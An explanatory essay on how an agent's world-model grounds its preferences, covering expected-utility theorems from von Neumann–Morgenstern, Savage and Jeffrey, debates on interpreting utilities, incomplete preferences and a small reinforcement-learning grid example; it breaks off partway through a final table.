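# How an agent's world-model grounds its preferences and aims

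## What it means to rank the states of a world-model

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their expected results, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a robot. In the standard view, an agent chooses using a world-model, which describes how the world might be and what each action would do to it, and a preference ordering, which ranks the possible results as better, worse or equally good. Philosophers and economists have studied the ordering for about a century, mostly taking the list of possible results as given, while engineers and neuroscientists have worked more on the model. The two are hard to separate because an agent can rank only the results it can tell apart using its model.

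A commuter reaches a bus stop at ten at night and does not know whether the last bus has gone. She can wait or walk. Her world-model contains two states, "the bus is still to come" and "the bus has gone". It also covers what she would see in each state and where each action leads. Other people tend to be waiting if the bus is still to come. Waiting gets her home quickly in the first state and wastes half an hour in the second, while walking takes an hour in both.

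Her belief is the probability she gives to each state. Suppose she starts at even odds, and would find people at the stop eight times in ten when the bus is still to come and two times in ten when it has gone. If she sees people waiting, her belief that the bus is coming rises by Bayes's rule to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Her preference ordering is a ride home first, an immediate walk second and a walk after a useless wait last. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose an action based on what she sees. In this case, she waits if others are waiting and otherwise walks.

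Her model leaves out the colour of the bus and the name of the driver. Two evenings that differ only in those respects are the same state in her model, so she has no preference between them.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses the usual symbols for these parts. The world is in a hidden state *z*, and the agent receives an observation *x* and takes an action *a*. The world-model is a pair (*p*, *T*), where *p* gives the probability of each state together with each observation, and *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. To update its belief, the agent first applies *T* to its old belief, then reweights each state by how probable the new observation would be in it. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history of observations and actions. Together, the world-model and policy determine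 the probability of every complete course of events. Preferences come in only when the agent has to choose between policies.

### The world, the model and the ranking

The world, the commuter's model of it, and her ranking of its states can each change separately. If the bus company has moved the last departure to half past nine and she hasn't heard, only the world has changed. If she reads the new timetable, her model changes. If she comes to enjoy walking at night, only her ranking changes. Levine illustrates the same separation with a delivery drone, which can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Even with a harmless goal, the drone is dangerous if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic.

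Some error of this kind is normal. *World model*, a short introduction written for agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), says a model's purpose is to predict the outcomes of candidate actions. An agent is a small part of the world and cannot hold a perfect copy of the whole, so a usable definition has to let a model be wrong to some degree. The agent also usually starts with a class of possible worlds rather than the right model, and narrows that class by something like Bayes's rule as observations arrive. The companion page *Values* says that an agent's values therefore have to be specified in terms of its world-model, which is a compressed and probably lossy description. If the model is wrong, it is unclear how good the actual state of the world is by the agent's own standard.

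### Why a ranking alone cannot guide choice

The simplest aim is a goal, which sorts states into two ranks, achieved and not achieved. The section *Agent Design Space* in Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* contrasts a goal with the aims of a doctor, who has to trade off suffering, life expectancy, cost and legal risk. The textbook also distinguishes ordinal preferences, where only the order matters (Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee, and black coffee to tea), from cardinal preferences, where the size of the differences matters too.

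An agent can choose actions by ranking states alone only if it knows what each action will lead to. In an example adapted from *Values*, going left keeps the world in a neutral state, while going right leads to a good state with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. The agent ranks good above neutral above bad, but this does not determine which way it should go, because the ranking does not specify whether a 0.6 chance of the improvement is worth a 0.4 chance of the loss.

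The usual remedy is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state. For each action, the agent multiplies each state's number by the probability that the action leads to that state, then adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one.

| Utility of bad, neutral, good | Chance of good on the right | Expected utility of right | Utility of left | Choice |
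|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | right |
| 0, 0.8, 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | left |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | left |

In the first two rows, the agent has the same ranking and the same model but turns opposite ways, because the neutral state lies at a different point on the scale from bad to good. From the first row to the third, the utilities stay fixed while the estimated chance of the good state falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The agent turns the other way because its model changed, even though it wants the same things.

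The utilities 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to probabilities. Poole and Mackworth, in the section *Preferences and Utility*, consider an agent that must choose between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The agent prefers the certain outcome at *p* = 0 and the gamble at *p* = 1, so its preference switches at some value of *p* in between. That value is the utility of the middling outcome, on a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 1. An agent that assigns the neutral state a utility of 0.8 would therefore give it up only for a gamble with a better than 80 per cent chance of the good state.

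### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding them up looks like one rule among many. An agent might instead look only at the worst case, or give extra weight to certainty. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an agent's preferences have to fit the expected-utility rule. Their theorem concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, and it has four axioms:

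1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, preferring one or holding them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if the agent holds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it holds C at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the agent's preference between them as it was.

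If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four, there is a function *u* from outcomes to real numbers such that, for any lotteries *L* and *M*,

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where *L*(ω) is the probability that *L* gives to the outcome ω, and the sign on the left means "at least as good as". The converse holds too: anyone who maximises the expectation of such a function satisfies the axioms. The function is unique except for its zero point and its scale, so that *u* may become *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. In the left-or-right case, utilities of 10, 20 and 30 do the same work as 0, 0.5 and 1. Going right then comes to 22 against 20 for going left, and the agent still goes right. For the same reason the numbers have no absolute meaning, and they give no way to compare how much two different agents care.

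The proof follows the flip-point idea. Continuity guarantees that, for each outcome, there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds equally good. The probability of the best outcome in that gamble becomes that outcome's utility. Independence lets the agent replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. The lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is the sum of the original outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The agent prefers whichever of two such gambles has the higher chance of the best outcome.

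How much this proves about real agents depends on the axioms, and critics have attacked each of them. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who would swap A for B and B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, ends up with A again but less money. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The answer depends partly on what a preference is. For economists who identify preferences with choices, preferences are automatically complete, since the agent will do one thing or the other. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may not have made that judgement.

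Continuity seems false to people who say they wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

The best-known case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, one of a hundred tickets decides the prize. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between a gamble that pays 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and one that pays 2,500 on 33, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people choose the gamble that pays 2,500. No utility function fits both answers. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the first answer requires 0.34 *u*(2,400)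 to exceed 0.33 *u*(2,500), and the second requires the reverse. The two problems differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay. Within each problem, those tickets pay the same under both options, so under independence they should not affect the choice. People who choose this way often stand by their answers when they see the conflict, and decision theorists still disagree about whether that makes them irrational.

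The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, as in a fair draw, but the commuter at the bus stop has only her own estimate. The American statistician Leonard Savage later derived both probability and utility from preferences alone.

### Utility, reward and value

Utilities, rewards and values are easy to confuse. A utility function scores states or histories so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected score. In reinforcement learning (the training of an agent by trial and error), a reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and training pushes the agent to make the sum of its rewards large. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state or action.

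In a chess program, the reward might be 1 for checkmate and 0 for every other move. The value of a promising position in the middle of the game might then be 0.7, if the program expects to win from there seven times in ten. The trained program's preferences need not match either number. Levine notes that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own utility function, especially where conditions differ from those of training. Value is always derived from another quantity. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, computes it directly from utility, as the discounted sum of the utilities the agent can expect as its history continues.

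### What an ordering can range over

The theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome. The narrowest option is the final state, such as Sam having coffee, but this is too narrow for some ordinary aims. In Poole and Mackworth's example, a robot must bring Sam coffee without making a mess, and "without making a mess" has to hold in every state along the way. A robot that spills the coffee, mops the floor and pours a second cup may end in the same state as one that never spilled, so preferring the robot that never spilled requires ranking more than final states. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) assigns utility to each transition between states, and Hibbard assigns it to whole histories of interaction.

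An agent can also rank its possible observations. Levine describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe. A creature whose distribution sits almost entirely at a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and acts to get warm, for example by putting on a coat. *Values* accepts that an agent could be built on observations alone but calls this a "fairly impoverished" kind of value. Some people rank actions themselves, and would keep a promise whatever the consequences. Agents can also care about their own internal states, as anyone in pain does, and then the world-model has to include the agent.

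Each time we widen what an agent can rank, its ordering can express more, so we learn less from the claim that it maximises utility. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. If we assign utility 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else, it maximises utility perfectly. The same method works for any policy. It also defeats the money-pump argument, since a person who keeps paying to trade in circles may just prefer histories that contain circular trades. Hibbard points out that when outcomes are whole histories, two different actions can never lead to the same outcome, because the history records which action the agent took. The independence axiom then no longer constrains the agent, because it only requires the agent to ignore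 what two options share, and these options share nothing.

So the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is empty unless someone specifies the outcomes in advance, and more narrowly than "everything the agent does". If the outcome is money or food, the claim can be tested, and an agent can fail the test. Levine adds a reason to expect many agents to pass, which is that agents whose trades leave them poorer tend to lose out to agents that avoid such trades.

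### Model, aim and policy

When the outcomes are fixed, the model, aim and policy constrain one another. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* defines the three separately. In that paper, a goal is a utility that stays the same in every environment, while each environment has its own starting conditions and its own rules for what an action does. The policy takes in both the goal and the history so far. The same goal can therefore require quite different behaviour in two environments.

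A model and an aim together determine the best policy, apart from ties. An observer who sees what an agent does and knows either its model or its aim can also infer something about the other, though less precisely. Suppose the observer knows that the agent in the left-or-right case has utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and sees it go right. The observer can conclude that the agent puts the chance of the good state at 0.5 or more. If the observer instead knows that the agent puts that chance at 0.6, and sees it go left, the observer can conclude that the neutral state has a utility of at least 0.6.

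We can infer much less from behaviour alone. An agent that goes left may be cautious, with a neutral utility of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.6, or pessimistic, with a neutral utility of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.4. Levine states the general result that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a model with a goal, and that no amount of observation will distinguish them.

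## Savage's omelette and how decision theory links preference to belief

Watching an agent repeatedly go left won't show whether it is cautious or pessimistic. Leonard Savage addressed this by considering many more choices than the agent will ever face. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he showed that if an agent ranks a wide enough range of acts consistently, the ranking determines both how probable the agent considers each state and how much it values each result.

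Savage's best-known example is an omelette. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and the cook holds a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. The table shows the result of each act in each state, with an illustrative utility in brackets, since Savage gave none.

| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs ruined (0) |
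| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (6) | five-egg omelette (8) |

Let *p* be the cook's probability that the egg is good. The bowl then has an expected utility of 10*p*, the saucer 9*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + 2*p*, and throwing the egg away 6*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 2*p*. She should throw the egg away if *p* is below 0.25, use the saucer if it is between 0.25 and 0.875, and use the bowl only if it is above 0.875. The last threshold is high because the bowl yields seven units less than the saucer if the egg is rotten, but only one unit more if it is good.

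In Savage's terms, a state is a description of the world that includes everything relevant, and a consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, Savage includes the answer in each state, which makes four states. If a spoiled omelette would leave her with a further decision, he splits the act into several, such as "break into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong". An act is therefore a complete plan, much like a policy.

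### Probabilities from bets

Savage proposed using bets to discover a person's beliefs rather than asking about them, because a person's answer may have nothing to do with how they act. Suppose someone has taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox. We ask them to pick one and offer a dollar if it turns out to be good. We also promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so that only the dollar is at stake. If they pick the brown egg, they think it is more likely to be good than the white one.

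This bet compares two acts that each have two possible results. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains that comparing acts with the same result in every state instead shows how the agent ranks the results themselves.

Bets of this kind give numerical probabilities if the agent can also bet on something finely divisible, such as a run of coin tosses. Suppose the cook considers all eight sequences of three tosses equally probable. Seven contain at least one head, so her probability for "at least one head" is 0.875. If she would rather stake a dollar on the sixth egg being good than on at least one head, her *p* is above 0.875, and with the utilities in the table she should use the bowl. Longer runs of tosses let us measure *p* as precisely as we like.

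With probabilities in hand, every act amounts to a lottery, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern method supplies the utilities.

Savage's theorem has seven postulates. If an agent's preferences satisfy them, there is exactly one probability function *P*, and a utility function *u* that is unique apart from its zero and scale, such that for any acts *f* and *g*

$$f \succeq g \iff \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

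*On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that the agent need not be aware of either function. Savage valued the postulates mainly as a way to check his own decisions for consistency, and thought they described real people only crudely.

### The sure-thing principle

Under the first postulate, the agent can rank all acts without cycles. The second comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle, which he introduced with a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy without waiting to find out.

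The formal version says that if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, those shared consequences should not affect which act the agent prefers. For example, one act might give the cook a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and another a five-egg omelette, while both give her toast if it is rotten. If she prefers the first act, she should still prefer it when both acts give her nothing instead of toast. This principle allows the agent to value each cell of the table separately and then add up the results. People who choose as Allais described violate it, just as they violate independence.

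Two further postulates separate belief from desire. The first is that the size of the prize does not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. The second is that learning which state holds never changes the ranking of consequences. The second seems false of someone who must choose between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic, since the choice depends on whether the picnic will be near water. Savage replied that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit. The postulate holds only if consequences are detailed enough to include whatever makes them good or bad.

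### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences. The omelette example has six consequences and two states, which makes 36 acts, and the cook can perform only three of them. One of the other 33 gives her a five-egg omelette and one good egg wasted when the egg is rotten, even though there is then no good egg to waste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar act, which gives someone a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The theorem requires such acts because the agent's ranking of consequences is revealed by her ranking of acts that have the same result in every state.

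*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends the requirement, arguing that it is harmless because we can always add hypothetical options without changing the agent's existing preferences. This shows that the cook could have preferences among all 36 acts, but not that she does, or that we could infer her beliefs from them. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't affect the weather, so to rank the gamble a person has to imagine a world where causation works differently.

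### Small worlds

Taken literally, the theory requires each person to choose one plan for the whole of life, in light of every way the world could be. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said people can't even plan a picnic that way. In practice they use what he called small worlds, which ignore most distinctions between states. If the cook considers only one egg out of a dozen, her state "this egg is rotten" covers 2,048 possible states of the dozen. Savage could not give a general rule for choosing a small world and left it to judgement and experience.

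The choice of states can change which act the theory recommends. The table assumes that a rotten egg would ruin the omelette. Suppose the cook thinks there is only an even chance of this, and that otherwise she would have a six-egg omelette that tastes a little odd, to which she gives a utility of 6. If she divides "rotten" into these two states, using the bowl is worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), and the threshold for using it falls from 0.875 to 0.8. At *p* = 0.85, the two-state table favors the saucer, with a utility of 8.7 against 8.5 for the bowl. The finer states raise the bowl's utility to 8.95, so she should use the bowl.

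The division of states matters even more if the cook has no evidence and gives every state she lists the same probability. If she lists "good" and "rotten", *p* is 0.5 and she uses the saucer. If she lists "good" and four ways of being bad, *p* is 0.2 and she throws the egg away.

She could fix the two-state table by writing 3 instead of 0 for the bowl with a rotten egg. But that entry would stand for a gamble between a ruined omelette and an odd-tasting one. Savage accepted that what we treat as a sure consequence in a small world is almost always an uncertain act in a larger one. In his example, a man called Jones is thinking of buying a convertible, which will be worth much more to him if he gets a long vacation in a warm part of the country.

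This has an awkward result for the betting test. Suppose Jones gives the vacation an even chance, and that the convertible is worth 3 to him if he gets the vacation and 1 if he doesn't, with no car worth 0. We offer him the convertible as a prize and ask which events he would rather stake it on. A bet on the vacation is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him. A bet on a coin event with probability *q* is worth 2*q*, since the car is worth 2 to him on average. He is indifferent at *q* = 0.75, so the test gives the vacation a probability of 0.75 although Jones believes it is 0.5. Savage derived the general formula. If *h* is the prize and *g* is what the agent gets otherwise, the test measures

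$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E(h-g \mid B)}{E(h-g)},$$

which is the true probability of the event *B*, multiplied by how much more the prize is worth if *B* happens than it is worth on average. When the vacation raises the value of every available prize in the same proportion, Jones's preferences can satisfy all seven postulates, and nothing in them reveals the mistake. Savage thought that people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he could not find a usable test to rule it out.

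The ambiguity between belief and desire therefore remains. Jones's preferences fit either a probability of 0.5 and a car whose value depends on the vacation, or a probability of 0.75 and a car whose value doesn't. Savage's theorem selects the second pair because it assumes that the utility of a consequence is the same in every state. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) credits the economists Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann with fully working out that the probabilities are not unique without this assumption.

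### Jeffrey's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey returned to the cook's problem in *Savage's Omelet* (1977). In his own theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker put into axioms, states, acts and consequences are all propositions, and the agent has a probability and a value for each. "I break the egg into the bowl" is a proposition, and so is "the egg is rotten". The value of a proposition *A* is what the agent should expect if *A* is true:

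$$V(A) = \sum_S P(S \mid A)\,V(A \wedge S),$$

where the propositions *S* divide up the possibilities, so that exactly one of them is true.

No proposition has to serve as a final consequence. Broome notes that the value of Savage's refreshing swim with friends depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp. The value of swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely the swimmer is to drown, and so on. Under Bolker's axioms the chain never ends, because every proposition divides into more specific ones.

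Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer however the agent divides the possibilities. In the omelette example, "bowl and rotten" covers a ruined omelette and an odd-tasting one, which are equally likely, so its value must be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. At *p* = 0.85, the value of using the bowl is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 3 = 8.95 with the two-way division and 0.85 × 10 + 0.075 × 0 + 0.075 × 6 = 8.95 with the three-way division. The answers always match because the value of each part is the weighted average of the values of its own parts. A cook who holds these beliefs but assigns 0 to "bowl and rotten" is inconsistent by Jeffrey's standard, while Savage's formula allows that value. But she can't use Jeffrey's formula to discover a possibility she has never considered.

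Jeffrey's agent also needs no impossible gambles. Its preferences can show which of two propositions it considers more probable. For example, an agent might value *A* and *B* equally, at 4, and a third proposition, *C*, at 10, where no two of the three can be true together. If *A* and *C* each have probability 0.2, "*A* or *C*" has a value of 7. If *B* has probability 0.4, "*B* or *C*" has a value of only 6, because *B* is more probable than *A* and so lowers the average more. An agent who prefers "*A* or *C*" therefore considers *A* less probable than *B*.

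The cost is that the numbers are less well determined. If we set the value of a certain truth at 0, then for suitable constants *a* and *c* the same preferences also fit

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,(cV(A)+1), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{aV(A)}{cV(A)+1}.$$

A job applicant might give herself an even chance of getting a job, and assign a value of 1 to getting it and −1 to not getting it. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, her probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and her values two-thirds and −2. All her preferences stay the same as long as nothing in her ranking has an original value of −2 or lower, so they don't determine whether she considers success more likely than failure. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, also note that preferences in Jeffrey's theory do not determine a single probability function. Broome explains that Savage gets unique probabilities by using a richer set of preferences,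 including those over causally impossible gambles. Jeffrey's numbers become as definite as Savage's only if values have no upper or lower limit.

Many philosophers object instead that *P*(*S* | *A*) treats an act as evidence about the world even where the act has no influence on it. Broome illustrates this with two selfish twins who think alike. Each receives 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one acts nastily, that twin receives 7 and the other nothing. Suppose the twins act alike nine times in ten. Jeffrey's formula then gives acting nicely a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and acting nastily 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, so it favours acting nicely. But whatever one twin does, the other gains by acting nastily. Savage's theory recommends acting nastily, because it doesn't let the probabilities of the states depend on the act. Broome answers that Jeffrey's formula correctly measures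 how good the news would be if you learned that you were about to act nicely, but that whether you should act nicely is a separate question. The two theories agree in the cook's case, since breaking an egg into a bowl is no evidence that it is fresh.

### Utility without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and its utility function assigns each configuration a number that a computer could calculate from a full description.

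Demski's first objection to defining utility over complete worlds is that it starts from the universe when it should start from the agent. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to contain a complete procedure for detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can assign a value directly to anything it can think about, so it can value tables and chairs as directly as quarks. It never has to evaluate a complete world, and the theory doesn't require complete worlds to exist.

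His other complaint concerns computability. An agent can press a button on any day, and it gets a utility of 10 if it ever does and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on every other day. A program that calculates utility from the string can read only finitely many digits before it answers. However many zeros it has read, a 1 could still follow, so no program can compute this utility function.

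An agent that has only expectations can update them with simple arithmetic, even when the underlying utility function is uncomputable. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at the start. After one day without a press, the probability of "never" rises to 2/3 and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days without a press, the probability is 4/5 and the expected utility is −6.

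In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, agreed that agents need preferences over high-level things, but said that Jeffrey's theory offers at most a hint of how to get them. A full account would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their values. Her own approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the problem while keeping a utility function, but it has its own restrictions.

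Kosoy was less convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and she showed that expectations do not always avoid the difficulty. Demski's example works because he chose convenient probabilities. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. A computer can easily simulate this process, but the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts. No program can compute this number, which is known as Chaitin's constant.

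Demski later wrote that he had combined three separate claims into a "false dichotomy": that beliefs can attach to events without complete worlds, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utilities then look less strange. Kosoy's example undermines only the third claim. The first two still stand, but they don't determine what an agent should do when it discovers new kinds of things to care about, which a later section covers.

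### Whether agents contain the numbers

Behaviourists, who include many economists, identify preferences with choices, so they treat the cook's probabilities and utilities as only a convenient summary of what she chooses or would choose. Mentalists, who include most philosophers of decision theory, take the numbers to describe her state of mind. Savage leaned towards the behaviourists, since he wanted decisions between acts, not introspection, to determine preferences.

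The theorems alone do not support the mentalist reading. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but this doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, exchanges his beliefs and desires for Moriarty's but somehow keeps his old preferences. The theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though these would no longer match his beliefs and desires. Similarly, a cook who follows her grandmother's rule of always using a saucer may have no opinion about whether the egg is rotten.

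Meacham and Weisberg also cite evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. Many people will drive across town to save ten dollars on groceries (40 dollars instead of 50), but not on a computer (2,285 dollars instead of 2,295). One could account for this by adding a special pleasure in large percentage discounts to the utility function, but Meacham and Weisberg object that utility would then be only what remains of a preference after we subtract belief.

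Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) derives what an agent ought to prefer from probabilities and utilities, rather than deriving probabilities and utilities from preferences. If they are defined as whatever fits an agent's preferences, the agent can't have preferences that conflict with them, and the advice to maximise expected utility is empty. Easwaran starts with a weak principle, that an agent should prefer an act that does better in a suitably strong sense in every state, and extends the ordering step by step by identifying acts between which the agent should be indifferent. The result includes every preference that the usual expected-utility calculation gives. On this approach decision theory gives advice, as it is ordinarily thought to, but the approach assumes that agents already have beliefs and utilities.

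Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, offers a better case for behaviourism than the old suspicion of mental states. She notes that people choose by habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and that a theory of consistent choice can cover all of these without specifying which led to a given choice. Her main argument concerns how finely decision theory describes options. Everyday explanations mention coarse desires, such as wanting coffee, but decision theory needs preferences between options like drinking coffee in the morning, when not running late, with enough left for a flatmate. Thoma finds it implausible that people have a separate attitude to each such option before they choose, even when they choose sensibly and for reasons.

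She concedes that even a behaviourist has to describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. Suppose the cook takes an egg from the left-hand box on Monday and from the right-hand box on Tuesday, because she has learned in between that the left-hand eggs are old. An observer who describes the options as "left" and "right" will think the cook contradicted herself. Her choices are the same on both days if the options are described as "the egg she believes is fresher" and "the egg she believes is older". So an observer can set aside how the cook came to want fresh eggs, but has to assume something about her world-model.

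### Preferences with gaps

All these theorems, except Easwaran's construction, assume completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two options. But some options may be too different to compare, such as life in the army and life in the priesthood in Easwaran's example. Savage considered allowing incomparable options. He guessed that this would be a "blind alley", but admitted that only someone enthusiastic enough to try it could find out.

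A set of utility functions, instead of a single one, can describe an agent with gaps in its preferences. The agent prefers one act to another if every function in the set gives the first act a higher expected utility. If the functions disagree, it has no preference. In the omelette table, washing a saucer lowers utility by one unit and wasting a good egg lowers it by two. Suppose the cook can't say which is worse, and her set contains every utility function in which washing the saucer lowers utility by between one and three units. If the reduction is *w*, the bowl beats the saucer when *p* is above 1 − *w*/8. She therefore prefers the bowl if *p* is above 0.875, prefers the saucer if *p* is below 0.625, and has no preference in between.

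This differs from indifference, which Savage tested for by adding a tiny bonus to one option and seeing whether it tipped the choice. At *p* = 0.8, the functions in the cook's set range from favouring the saucer by 0.6 to favouring the bowl by 1.4, so a bonus of 0.1 for either act doesn't settle the choice. A behaviourist who looks only at a single choice can't tell the two states apart.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in asking only that incomplete preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the agent could fill in the gaps without breaking any other requirement of rationality. Each utility function in the cook's set is one way to fill in the gaps. If her beliefs are also vague, each member of the set must pair a probability function with a utility function.

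### Properties the agent attends to

The cook may build her utilities from features of each consequence, such as the size of the omelette, the washing-up and the waste. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains when she can do this by adding up a score for each feature. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three features, this works exactly when her ranking of consequences that differ only in some features never depends on the features they share. In the textbook's example of a failure, a tenant prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost 500 pounds a month, but prefers the beach flat when both cost 400. Because the preference changes with the shared rent, no scores for size, location and cost can add up to match it.

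The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that an agent does not attend to every property of an option. In their account, the agent compares two options by taking the properties of each that motivate it at the time and consulting a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. The account places two conditions on preferences. If two options have the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them. If new properties begin to motivate the agent but neither option has any of them, the preference between those options does not change.

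An agent's preferences can therefore change without any new information. Suppose the cook puts *p* at 0.4. If she cares about waste, using the saucer is worth 7.8 to her and throwing the egg away is worth 7.2, so she uses the saucer. If waste doesn't occur to her, a five-egg omelette is worth 8 to her whether or not she has thrown away a good egg, so she throws the egg away. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and so is her underlying ranking of combinations of properties.

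Thoma counts Dietrich and List among those who regard preferences as mental states because preferences help explain choices. But a single choice can have several possible explanations. One cook throws the egg away because she ignores waste. Another cares about waste but puts *p* at only 0.2, so using the saucer is worth 7.4 to her and throwing the egg away is worth 7.6. Savage's bet can distinguish these two cooks. If each can choose to win a dollar either if the egg is good or if two coins both land heads, the cook who ignores waste will bet on the egg, and the cook who thinks it is probably rotten will bet on the coins.

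## A learner in a small grid and the aims that reward can express

Savage's cook makes one choice, but many agents make a series of choices, each of which affects what they can do next. The standard model of this in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

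A learner starts at the bottom left of a grid with two rows and three columns. It can move up, down, left or right. Each move works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the learner stays where it is. It also stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. Entering the top right square earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. All other steps earn 0, and γ is 0.9.

On the square just left of the goal, a learner that keeps trying to move right either gets the reward at once or tries again one step later. The value *V* of that square is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × *V*, which gives *V* = 0.98. One square further back, *V* is 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × *V*), which gives 0.86. In general, the value of a state *s* under a policy π is

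$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\big[R(s,\pi(s),s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

where *T* gives the probability of each next state and *R* the reward. A reward on one square thus gives every other square a value. Under the best policy, the values are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.86 | 0.98 | goal |
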